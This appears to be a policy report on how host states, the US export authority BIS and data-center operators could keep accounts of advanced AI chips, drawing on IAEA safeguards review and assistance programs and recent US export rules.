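A government has to ask for an ISSAS review. Any state with a safeguards agreement can request one, even if it has almost no nuclear activity. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department approves each mission. The agency encourages states to apply a year ahead. Six to nine months before the visit, the team leader and a coordinator usually spend two or three days with the national authority to agree on the scope, the sites and what must stay confidential.

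The state then assesses itself. For each area under review, it writes three or four pages on how its system meets the IAEA's conditions. It names the gaps and explains what it is doing about each, including the money, staff and equipment it has committed. The team must receive these pages, with the relevant laws and procedures, at least two months before it arrives. The IAEA added self-assessment criteria in 2021, and Bangladesh was the first to use them, in 2022, according to the agency's *Guiding Countries in Strengthening their State Systems of Accounting for and Control*. This could be the most valuable step for a ministry new to chips, because its officials would have to agree in writing on who does what before any outsider arrived.

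The team typically has four to seven members, including a legal expert, a safeguards inspector and specialists from other countries. The host agrees to the final list of members, and the inspector must come from a section of the IAEA that does not inspect the host. A chip review would need a similar rule, which would exclude the BIS officers who police the host's imports.

The visit lasts three to seven working days. Reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people at work, both in the authority's offices and at facilities. Their report does not attribute remarks to individuals, so an accountant can admit that the monthly figures arrive late without getting into trouble. For each topic, the IAEA lists a condition that the state should meet, the documents that would show that it does, and sample questions. For example, the authority should have rules for finding and resolving differences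 between a shipper's figures and a receiver's. Reviewers ask which regulation contains the rules and what happens when a difference exceeds the limit. They also ask about daily practice, such as who analyzes inspection reports. The IAEA tells its reviewers not to treat the questions as a yes/no checklist.

The team sorts its findings into three grades:

- A recommendation is advice to fix something, and it must rest on the state's safeguards agreement or on one of the IAEA's main guidance documents.
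- A suggestion is a proposal for doing better, and it can rest on other documents or on the reviewers' own experience.
- A good practice is something that goes beyond the obligations and that other states could copy.

This grading would cause a problem for chips because no agreement or guidance document states what a chip registry must do. Reviewers would have no basis for recommendations and could only make suggestions, which a ministry can more easily set aside. Someone would first have to write a standard, even if it were only a few pages long.

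The team presents its findings at an exit meeting and aims to send a draft report within a month. The state then has a month to correct factual errors, but at that stage it cannot change the recommendations. The final report is due within three months of the visit and includes an action plan with targets and dates. The IAEA tracks the plan and ideally reviews it every year. If the state requests a follow-up mission, it typically takes place two to four years later.

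#### Objections to the review

Because reviews are voluntary, a government with something to hide can decline. Few governments have asked for one. Between 2004 and October 2021, the IAEA carried out 24 missions in 23 countries, at a time when 178 states had safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is about one state in eight. A scheme for chips that relied on requests might never cover the hosts that worry Washington most.

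States that do ask may want the report for use at home. An ISSAS report can serve as "leverage towards national decision makers", according to *IAEA SSAC Advisory Service Missions (ISSAS)*, a page that Indonesia's nuclear regulator, BAPETEN, hosts for the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network. An official who has failed to get inspectors from the finance ministry can point to the IAEA's report. Reviewers can also raise matters that officials would rather not raise themselves. In Ghana, IAEA experts on a separate ten-day review of nuclear and radiation safety urged the government to protect its regulator's independence, though they could not compel it to.

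The host selects the facilities that the review team assesses and decides whether anyone beyond the authorities, the contributors and the relevant IAEA staff will see the report. This is reasonable for a service meant to help the host. But a chip review would also be for the exporting state and perhaps the public, who would learn nothing from a confidential report on sites that the host had picked. The host could fix this at the preparatory meeting by agreeing to publish the findings and to let the team choose some of the sites from a complete list.

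The most serious objection is that ISSAS evaluates a state's accounting system, not whether its declarations are true. The IAEA says a mission "is not a safeguards inspection". A state could have excellent laws, trained staff and a well-kept database, receive a favorable report, and still leave a warehouse out of its accounts. IAEA inspectors check nuclear declarations separately. No international inspectorate does this for chips, so a favorable review of a registry would show outsiders only that the government was able to keep honest accounts.

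### From review to assistance

COMPASS is the IAEA's program for acting on such findings. Its first regular cycle began in January 2024 with a needs assessment based on an ISSAS mission. IAEA staff and national officials then agreed on priorities in six areas, from law to training, and in July and August wrote a work plan for each state with a timetable and performance indicators. From August the IAEA matched each state with up to three partner states that had relevant experience. The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* describes these steps and adds that an officer in Vienna is responsible for each country and that managers check progress every quarter.

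The help is mostly ordinary administrative work. Lawyers review draft regulations with national officials, and accountants help write procedures. The IAEA also runs training courses, advises on computer systems, helps buy equipment and arranges visits abroad. During the pilot phase, the Czech Republic gave four webinars, hosted three technical visits and sent an expert to one of the participating states. A chip ministry would need much the same help, with data center engineers in place of nuclear specialists.

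#### The pilot

Seven states took part in the pilot between September 2020 and March 2023: Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The IAEA's *COMPASS*, a summary in its 2023 annual report, lists 96 activities under seven work plans. By 2022, six of the seven states had received training on the legal basis of safeguards and help reviewing their laws. The IAEA says the assistance led to new laws, regulations or procedures across the group.

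The agency mostly reports these results for the seven states together, so it is hard to tell which state passed a law and which only revised a manual. Two states have described their own part: Malaysia, whose account appears below, and Türkiye. Türkiye was preparing for its first nuclear power plant and needed to train its regulator in control and the plant's staff in accounting. An official of the regulator praised the IAEA's experts for fitting their help to those needs.

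After the pilot ended, Saudi Arabia accepted full accounting. Between July 2024 and June 2025 it gave up its small quantities protocol, an arrangement for states with very little nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Saudi Arabia had the original version of the protocol, which suspends the duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify. COMPASS may have made full accounting easier to accept, but the country was also building its first research reactor, which would have ended its eligibility for the protocol anyway.

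Counts of activities are weak evidence, because holding a workshop does not show that anyone's accounts improved. Better evidence would be fewer errors in a state's reports to the IAEA, or smaller unexplained differences between its records and what inspectors count. The IAEA plans a long-term evaluation of whether COMPASS has a lasting effect on national systems. So far, the pilot shows that governments will accept this sort of help and that it can produce regulations within two or three years, but not that the accounts became more accurate.

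#### The cycle that began in 2024

Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined for the 2024–2026 cycle. The table draws on the progress brief and, for the Vienna workshop, on the Ghana Embassy.

| State | ISSAS review | Assistance reported by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 2022, before it joined | Joint review of regulations, accounting training for the regulator, a mock inspection at the Rooppur power plant, a webinar on management systems |
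| Ghana | Mid-2024 | Two rounds of online consultation on writing procedures, a four-day joint review of nuclear law and regulations in Vienna |
| Cameroon | Mid-2024 | Launch events and bilateral meetings |
| Bolivia | March 2025 | Launch events and bilateral meetings |

In 2024 the IAEA delivered 16 activities, eight of them launch events or bilateral meetings. According to its 2025 report, it delivered 20 between July 2024 and June 2025, including two joint reviews of regulations, two national training courses and the mock inspection. The two periods overlap by six months, so the figures can't be added together. Bangladesh, which already had its review and was building a large power plant, received much of the specific help in the first year. Cameroon and Bolivia were still near the beginning.

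A state that joined without a recent review spent a good part of its first year finding out what it needed, and Bolivia's review came 14 months into a three-year cycle. A program for chip registries would do better to require the self-assessment before a state joins.

#### Who pays

COMPASS relies mainly on voluntary contributions on top of the dues that IAEA members must pay. Nine states had given money to the current cycle by the end of its first year, and others helped in kind. The program has taken in only 11 states since 2020, and the IAEA says it needs further contributions to continue. Training that foreign governments provide directly can also stop when a donor's priorities change.

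Money should be less of an obstacle for the chip hosts. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are among the nine financial donors, and Saudi Arabia received help in the pilot, then paid for help to other states in the next cycle. Singapore is also a partner. The IAEA can already charge a state for all or part of its own ISSAS mission, and a country that is attracting billions of dollars in data centers could afford to pay for a similar mission for chips.

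### What Malaysia gained from COMPASS

Malaysia has therefore been through this process once. Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an assistant director at its Department of Atomic Energy, called COMPASS "a game changer" in an IAEA article about the program's next cycle. She said it had helped her department find the gaps in its safeguards work. Over two years, the department had reviewed its regulations, developed technical guidelines and license conditions, and improved staff training.

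The praise comes from an official whose department received the help, in an article by the agency that provided it, so it should count for less than an independent evaluation. But her list is specific, and nearly everything on it would be useful for chips. Malaysia has no license conditions for holding accelerators and no technical guidelines for counting them.

The officials who handle AI chips have none of this experience. The Department of Atomic Energy is part of the science ministry, while MITI, the trade ministry, issues the export permits for AI chips and the Digital Ministry is drafting the data center bill. The two ministries would benefit from Malaysia's experience most quickly by borrowing a few of the department's staff, who know how to write a reporting rule and what an inspector needs from a license. The staff could not simply copy their own system, because Malaysia has one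 small research reactor and no nuclear power plants, but had 55 data centers in operation in November 2026, with new hardware constantly arriving. Procedures that suit a handful of licensees who have known the inspector for years may fail with dozens of landlords and an unknown number of tenants.

### Twelve questions for a chip registry

The questions below adapt the IAEA's specimen questions to chips. The answers describe Malaysia in early December 2026 and rely on what ministers, ministries and the press had made public. A real team would also have internal documents and interviews, which might improve some of the answers.

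1. Which body does the law make responsible for the accounts? None yet, and several bodies hold parts of the record. The IAEA accepts a system with several bodies, provided that the duties of each are clearly defined.
2. Is that body separate from those that promote the industry? It would not be if the job went to MITI. The bill could still create a separate body.
3. May inspectors enter any room that contains chips, at any time? In part. MITI's staff visit data centers as regular monitoring, but it is unclear whether a tenant could refuse to unlock its server room.
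4. Must every holder report its stock, and each change to it, by a fixed date? No. The planned law starts with the number of GPUs that data centers bring in.
5. How often must holders count their chips, and how completely? Malaysia has no rule on this.
6. What happens when the seller's figure and the buyer's figure differ? There is no set procedure.
7. Does customs pass its import data to the body that keeps the accounts? Only case by case, as in the November check on re-exports.
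8. Is there a database of every site, its stock, its transfers and the people responsible? A small part of one exists, in the investment authority's files.
9. How soon must a holder report a loss? There is no deadline, although the digital minister was considering a duty to report incidents.
10. What can the authority do to a holder that keeps bad records? Very little. The penalties for illegal exports are severe, but Malaysia does not license the holding of chips, so it has no license to suspend. Nuclear authorities can begin with a warning letter and work up.
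11. Have the staff and budget grown with the industry? Ministers have described new duties for companies but not a new inspectorate.
12. Has each holder named a person who answers for its records, and to whom does that person report? Malaysia has no such requirement for chips.

Malaysia has something to build on for questions 3, 7, 8 and 10, and close to nothing for the other eight. Most of the gaps are missing rules, and the government is already writing a law. Parliament could settle the questions about responsibility, reports, counts, losses and named staff in a few clauses. Staffing will take longer, and independence is the hardest to arrange because it means taking power away from a ministry.

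#### Adding a test of the records

Good answers to all twelve questions would still not show that the registry is accurate. A review team could test this during its visit by choosing servers at random from the registry and going to look for them. If a fraction p of the listed servers is missing and the team checks n of them, the chance of choosing at least one missing server is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

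If 1% of the servers were missing, a check of 300 would find at least one missing server about 95% of the time. If 0.1% were missing, the team would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. A small team could probably check 300 in a week if the halls were close together, but not 3,000. The team should sample servers rather than single accelerators, because a smuggler is more likely to remove a whole machine than one chip from each of eight machines.

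This test finds only servers that are on the list but missing from the hall. To find servers that nobody listed, the team would have to start from the sellers' invoices and look up each serial number in the registry. The host does not have those invoices unless the sellers or the exporting government provide them, so even a strong host authority depends on outsiders for the opening stock. The IAEA has the same problem and has found no way around it. It no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about states that still have the original small quantities protocol (13 in June 2025), partly because they have never had to submit an initial report.

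#### Whether a host would want to know

COMPASS can give officials skills, software and model regulations, but it cannot make a government want accurate accounts. In the nuclear case, a treaty supplies much of the motive. According to the IAEA, 182 states have a legal duty to maintain an accounting system. All but the few that still have the original small quantities protocol must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, which has the right to check. Malaysia's nuclear officials asked for help with a job they already had to do, but no treaty requires the country's trade ministry to account for chips. The pressure to do that comes from Washington, and a government that faces it may prefer a registry that looks good to one that finds missing chips.

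Malaysia's behavior so far is mixed evidence on this point. Its trade minister volunteered in parliament that the government did not know who was importing the chips, which is an odd admission if the government only wants to look good. His ministry also asked for the American list of buyers, although it had said three weeks earlier that it was already checking for re-exports.

Time may be a bigger constraint than motive. If Malaysia followed the ISSAS timetable and applied in January 2027, the team would visit in January 2028 and report by April. Parliament may well have passed the data center law by then. But MITI and the Digital Ministry could write the self-assessment without a foreign team in the first months of 2027, while they can still change the draft bill.

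## Second view: the exporting state should keep the accounts

On the second view, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should keep the accounts because it already licenses advanced chips, investigates smuggling and posts officers abroad, including in the UAE. A new authority in the host state needs a law, inspectors and an initial count of the chips already there before its accounts are reliable, and chips keep arriving in the meantime.

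BIS can also get better evidence than any host state. A few American companies design most advanced chips, so their sales records cover most of the chips that have arrived in any country. In the Megaspeed case, the US Commerce Department could ask Nvidia for its records, while Malaysia and Singapore had to ask Washington. US rules also continue to apply to a controlled chip after its first sale. If a company in Johor resells accelerators to a buyer in Bangkok, Malaysian law covers the export and Thai law covers the import, but US rules can cover the whole transaction.

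BIS can also refuse the next shipment. A host government may hesitate to close a data center that it spent years attracting. Even if the data center stays open, an operator that cannot buy the next generation of chips will lose customers, so it has a reason to answer BIS's questions even though American officials have no right to enter its building. In the Gulf, where the largest buyers are close to the state, a BIS official who finds chips missing does not work for that state.

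Although the United States is treated as the exporting state, many of these chips never pass through it. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, and companies in Taiwan and elsewhere build the servers. American customs has no declaration for a server that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, and BIS learns of the shipment only if someone needed a license or had to report it. The quality of the American accounts therefore depends on the rules in force, which have changed repeatedly since 2024 for the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

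### Private assurances

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. American officials had worried about G42's links with Chinese suppliers, so the two companies signed a binding agreement that gave the US and UAE governments assurances about the security of the technology. Microsoft told Reuters that it could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. The companies have kept the text private. The agreement was weak as an accounting arrangement because Microsoft was to police a partner in which it had just invested.

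In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The same week, it agreed on a technology framework with the UAE and signed a broader economic partnership with Saudi Arabia, and Humain announced plans to buy Nvidia chips. These were statements of intent, and the governments' public summaries included no procedure for counting chips.

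In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved G42 and Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, a Blackwell-generation Nvidia model, if they met "security and reporting requirements" that the department did not publish. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies must report serial numbers, how often they must count their chips, or whether BIS may check.

Even the quantity is hard to use. Nvidia also gives the name GB300 to a module with one ordinary processor and two accelerators, so a careless reader could take the allowance to be 70,000 accelerators. An "equivalent" is a measure of computing power, so a company could also fill its allowance with a larger number of weaker chips. An inspector therefore cannot compare the allowance with a count of chips until someone states which models the company bought.

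G42's compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, is a set of controls meant to satisfy American requirements on who can reach the hardware and how the company protects it. G42 has also proposed a common operating picture, a military term for one current display that several parties share. It would presumably let officials in Washington and Abu Dhabi see the same chip records at the same time. That would address a common complaint about the second view, that it leaves the host uninformed. But the data would come from G42, the company the officials would be checking. If G42 left 200 accelerators off the display, both governments would see the same wrong number. Officials would still have to choose serial numbers from Nvidia's sales records and look for the machines in person.

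### The UAE rule of July 2026

Eight months after those approvals, BIS removed the license requirement for G42. The change, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July.

Until then the UAE belonged to Country Group D:4, an American list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS was enforcing its license requirement for advanced chips against the countries on that list and two others. The July rule took the UAE off D:4 and put it in A:5, a group of favored partners. On its own, that move would have freed every buyer in the UAE from the requirement. BIS therefore wrote a separate one for the UAE and exempted only shipments whose final recipient and end users are all approved:

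- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can apply. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record".

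The rule leaves gaps in the accounts. BIS left the address column blank beside G42 and Core42, so the public list does not show which sites may hold the chips. Purchasers and intermediaries need not be on the list, so a chip can pass through an unlisted distributor on its way to an approved company. BIS also expects about 50 fewer license applications a year across all the goods the rule covers, and puts the saving at $950. Those applications would have recorded who was buying, what and for whom, and that information is worth much more than $950 to an agency that is supposed to keep accounts.

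#### Becoming American

G42 and Core42's status is temporary. BIS explains in the rule that if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", 270 days after the rule took effect, they will have to apply to keep it. Under a stricter note attached to the list, the authorization expires on that date unless BIS announces otherwise, apparently even if they are U.S. companies by then. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as April 10, but the official text has April 6 in both places.

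BIS did not define a "U.S. company". G42 might only have to incorporate in the United States, or it might have to move its headquarters or change its owners. In a registry, any of these would change the owner entry but leave the location as Abu Dhabi. In practice, Washington would gain legal reach, since American courts and agencies can compel an American company to produce its records. The exporting state would then hold some of the power over G42 that a host normally has over companies on its territory, which the UAE might not welcome.

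### The interim rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is more ambitious. It deals with chips that stay in their racks while a customer abroad uses them. It took effect on 19 November as an interim rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments.

BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100, Nvidia's leading accelerator of 2022, could therefore generally rent one in Johor.

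Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

#### From 12 million TPP to a number of chips

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

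TPP of one H100 ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800, or roughly 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

This agrees with a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many accelerators would fill 94 servers at eight to a server, and would draw about one megawatt at 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, the invented figure used earlier for Malaysia. Speedmatrix was leasing 18 megawatts from DayOne alone. The law firm WilmerHale considers the threshold low, and notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed license-free small orders more than twice as large.

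It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A GB300 accelerator performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 of them reach the threshold of 12 million. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer could rent two racks without a license but not three. A company with an allowance of 35,000 GB300s would need a license to rent about 0.6% of them to a Chinese customer, so a registry that is accurate to within 1% could miss an unlicensed rental of that size.

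TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental seems not to count. On a plain reading, a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets about 36 times as much computing. It is also unclear whether BIS will add together the computing power of different customers. In introducing the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold together but not individually.

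#### Customer checks

Suppliers are expected to collect evidence that a data center has checked its customers, including whether anyone in the embargoed countries owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This puts pressure on landlords that know little about their tenants. A landlord that has promised its tenants confidentiality may have to break that promise or lose its supply of chips.

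The checks must cover more than the direct customer. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains models for a Chinese company, the computing power counts toward the threshold. Computing power at separate sites counts together if the operator runs them as one pool. A new customer can also create a duty for chips installed years ago, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, regardless of who originally shipped the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to keep a running total of computing power for each customer group across linked sites. Governments find this total the hardest part of a registry to compile.

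BIS also claims that an older rule required a license where a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. If BIS is right, some operators have been breaking the law without knowing it, and they would need several years of records of each customer's share of the computing power to find out.

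Data centers already providing large amounts of computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for online shops and social media, if the supplier files details of the arrangement. Katten notes that a passage in the rule's introduction suggests these operators will also need a license after 90 days.

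#### Five countries and a monthly report

BIS now also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt on condition that the supplier, rather than the recipient, reports to BIS every month. The report is due on the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it must identify:

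- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export-control classification, product name and product code
- the TPP, quantity and date

For American buyers, this is close to the list that Malaysia's trade minister asked Washington for. License files should provide much the same information about other buyers.

### How the two rules fit together for the UAE

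Holland & Knight presents the UAE license requirement as new in November, but the July text shows that BIS was already enforcing it. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the November rule keeps the requirement as it stood in July, and that BIS will review applications with a presumption of approval. The July list also remains in effect. Saudi Arabia is still in group D:4 and needs licenses, with the same presumption.

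| Destination and recipient | US license | Routine record for BIS |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, listed recipient | Not needed | No monthly report |
| UAE, anyone else | Needed, approval presumed | License application |
| Saudi Arabia | Needed, approval presumed | License application |
| Five new countries, US-headquartered recipient | Not needed | Monthly report from the supplier |
| Five new countries, anyone else | Needed, case by case | License application |

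The data-center control applies in addition to the rules in every row. Approval under the July list does not override restrictions on particular uses and users, and The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) confirms that these restrictions include the new control. G42 would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, even though it had needed none to receive them.

Under the two rules together, a supplier that delivers servers to Microsoft in Johor must report the quantity to BIS within weeks, but it doesn't have to file a monthly report when it delivers the same servers to Microsoft in Abu Dhabi. The customer checks apply in both places, but suppliers only have to keep that evidence and produce it on request. BIS therefore gets a better regular record of American companies' chips in Malaysia, which it considers a diversion risk, than of G42's chips in the UAE, unless the unpublished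 conditions of 2025 require similar reports.

### What the reports would contribute to a registry

The table sets the monthly reports, and the license files where they add something, against the ten functions of a credible registry.

| Function | What BIS gets |
|---|---|
| Define what counts | Yes, by classification and TPP |
| Bind everyone with custody | Partly: the data-center control reaches any holder, but only suppliers report |
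| Establish an opening stock | No |
| Record changes by serial number | Deliveries by product code and quantity, with no serial numbers in the published list |
| Match to customs declarations | Only if BIS and the host exchange records |
| Require physical counts | No |
| Inspect independently | Visits that need the host's permission |
| Record owners, operators and remote users | Parties, parents and end users; suppliers keep the evidence on remote customers |
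| Chase discrepancies | BIS can investigate and refuse licenses, but has no count to compare with |
| Allow an outside check | No |

The reports are most useful for receipts, where Malaysia's own records are weakest, and much less useful after delivery. Suppose a supplier delivers 4,096 accelerators to an American cloud company in Johor and reports them correctly. Over the next year the company returns 230 faulty units, receives 230 replacements and scraps 60. If the supplier reports the replacements as ordinary deliveries, BIS will have a total of 4,326 for a hall that contains 4,036. Returns and scrapping explain the 290 missing accelerators in this example, but the reports would be the same if the company had sold them to a smuggler.

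The reports capture declared resales better. The first exporter must report, and so must anyone who re-exports the chips or transfers them within one of the five countries to an exempt recipient. If one American company in Malaysia sells chips to another, the sale should therefore appear in a monthly report. BIS could use these reports to keep a running balance for each company, but only honest sellers would report their sales, and without serial numbers BIS could not tell whether an accelerator in the buyer's data hall had come from the seller's.

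BIS could improve the reports by adding serial numbers and extending the duty to returns and disposals. It could also ask each recipient for an annual count. These changes would still leave out the chips that arrived before November 2026. Nvidia's past sales records would help with those, but they list the first buyer, who may have sold the chips since.

### Objections to leaving the accounts with Washington

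Some of the terms are secret. The IAEA also keeps a state's nuclear data confidential, but anyone can read the obligations in INFCIRC/153 and judge whether they would detect cheating. Nobody outside the parties can do that for the Microsoft agreement or the approvals of November 2025. The two rules of 2026 are an improvement, because BIS published them and lawyers have already identified ambiguities in them. BIS still does not publish the conditions it attaches to individual licenses.

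The terms also change quickly. G42 went from buying chips under reporting conditions to buying them without a license in eight months, and its present status may lapse next April. The chips it received under the earlier approvals presumably still carry their conditions, while those it has received since July may carry none, so two accelerators of the same model in neighboring racks could be under different reporting duties. A registry needs comparable figures over years, and the United States has not kept one set of terms long enough to produce them.

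WilmerHale also raises the possibility that BIS lacks the legal authority for part of the November rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. If a court found that BIS cannot regulate the renting out of computing power, the exporting state would lose its best source of information about remote users.

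Washington's purpose is also narrower than keeping a general account. It wants to keep computing power from China and a few other countries, and the threshold, the customer checks and the exemption for recommender systems all follow from this. A host government has other uses for a registry, such as planning its electricity supply, taxing imports or knowing what a flood has destroyed. BIS has no reason to follow a chip that an approved American company uses for European customers. Its records also would not cover accelerators made in China, which a host may buy more of if American terms become a burden.

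The exporter has much the same conflict of interest as Malaysia's trade ministry, because the Commerce Department both polices chip exports and wants American companies to win foreign markets. In a 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". In July it justified letting the UAE receive chips without a license partly by citing military and commercial ties. The UAE might also have met a strict technical standard, but BIS published none to measure it against.

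Finally, the host may learn nothing. The reports go to BIS, and published descriptions of the rule mention no duty to pass them on. American law keeps license information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Singapore's prime minister has already complained of incomplete answers. Without seeing the accounts, the host cannot correct them. For example, BIS might believe that a data hall in Johor holds 4,326 accelerators when it holds 4,036. A Malaysian inspector could go in and count them, but would have no way of knowing that the count differed from BIS's figure.

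### Whether leverage makes hosts act

Supporters of the second view answer this last objection well by arguing that American pressure has made hosts build their own controls. Malaysia introduced export permits for American AI chips in July 2025 after Washington pressed it, and its ministers described a data center law in November 2026, during the Megaspeed affair. The timing fits the argument, although Malaysia also wants the law for its own reasons, including electricity planning.

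The November rule makes the incentive explicit. When BIS reviews a license for Malaysia or one of the other four countries, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the American system. Cooperation can be rewarded, as it was when BIS improved the UAE's status and called it a regional leader in strategic trade controls.

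Pressure of this sort gets laws passed quickly, but it gives a host little reason to want accurate accounts, because a government that expects punishment for diversion may prefer not to find any. Malaysia's planned disclosure duty also covers only the chips on Washington's list, which meets the exporter's needs better than those of a Malaysian regulator. BIS could change the incentive by treating a host that finds and reports its own discrepancies more favorably than one that reports none. It would not need new powers, since the rule lets it consider cooperation.

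Host governments can also ask for better terms now, because BIS is taking comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027. Malaysia could propose that suppliers add serial numbers to their monthly reports and send a copy to the host government, and that BIS share the equivalent details from the licenses it grants. Malaysian customs would then have the names Johari requested and serial numbers to check when shipments arrive.

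## Third view: rely on the operators' own records

The companies that run Malaysia's data halls may well have a running count of the accelerators inside, which neither Malaysia nor BIS has. Amazon, Microsoft and Google track each server from delivery to destruction because they rent accelerators by the hour and lose income when one goes missing. They also have to know which machines are under warranty and which contain customers' data. Supporters of the third view would leave the record-keeping to companies like these and have outsiders audit it.

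A small agency would struggle to build records as good as the operators' own. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 50,000 accelerators would replace 225 a year, or about four a week, on top of new deliveries and moves between halls. The operator's system can record each replacement as a technician makes it, whereas an agency that received a monthly file would usually be weeks behind. The agency would also create a central list of where the country keeps its most expensive chips, which thieves and foreign spies would want.

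### How a cloud company tracks a server

Tracking starts with the purchase order. The manufacturer sends a file of serial numbers, and staff at the loading dock scan the boxes against it. They attach the company's own asset tag, usually a barcode, so that machines from different makers share one numbering scheme. The technician who installs the server records its building, row, rack and slot.

After that, software can do much of the checking. A typical server contains a small management processor that works even when the main processors are off and can list the serial numbers of many parts inside. The operator's software queries the management processors over the network and compares the results with the database. If a server's accelerator doesn't match the one in the database, the software opens a ticket for someone to find out why.

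Amazon Web Services' *Data Center Controls* page describes a central inventory that stores the owner, location, status and maintenance history of the company's equipment. Staff scan equipment after buying it and keep track of anything under repair. People have to badge out of server rooms as well as in, and an alarm goes off if someone holds a door open, so an employee would find it hard to walk out with an accelerator.

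Faulty parts go back to the manufacturer under a return number, and retired racks go to a disposal site. Staff at Amazon's regional hubs wipe the parts that store data, take the racks out of service, and test and repair used components. Iron Mountain's *data center decommissioning hyperscale grade audit compliance checklist* describes how the disposal contractor checks its software's list against physical scans, then sends each item for destruction or resale.

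| Stage | Operator's record | Matching record outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Order and serial numbers | Seller's invoice and shipment file |
| Arrival | Dock scan and asset tag | Customs declaration, carrier's waybill |
| Installation | Building, rack and slot | None |
| Operation | Replies to network queries | Chip maker's data, if its software is running |
| Repair | Return number, replacement's serial number | Manufacturer's returns log |
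| Disposal | Certificate of destruction, or sale | Contractor's or buyer's record |

An operator can alter its own database, but at most of these stages someone else has a record to check it against. No one else has a record of installation, so someone has to inspect the site.

### What the audits cover

Cloud companies use outside audits to reassure their customers. SOC 2 is an American standard for reports in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over matters such as availability and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security whose controls include an inventory of assets and the safe disposal of equipment.

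AWS reports in *data layer*, another of its pages on physical security, that outside auditors check the company against more than 2,600 requirements a year. On site, the auditors may review camera footage, try the door controls, examine equipment and test how staff dispose of storage devices.

None of this is a count of accelerators. An auditor testing the inventory might choose 25 new servers and check that each has an entry, which would show that staff follow the procedure. The auditor would not normally ask whether other servers had bypassed the procedure, whether American export rules allowed the purchase, or who was using the machines. The company also decides which sites and services the audit covers, so a parent company's certificate may not cover its hall in Johor. SOC 2 reports usually go only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential, so a host government would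 have to ask for a copy.

Disposal is a particular weakness because the audits mainly concern data. AWS keeps storage devices under its control until it has wiped or destroyed them according to a published American standard. These rules hardly apply to an accelerator, which loses the contents of its main memory when the power goes off. A company could pass every test of its disposal process while selling working accelerators to a dealer who ships them to China.

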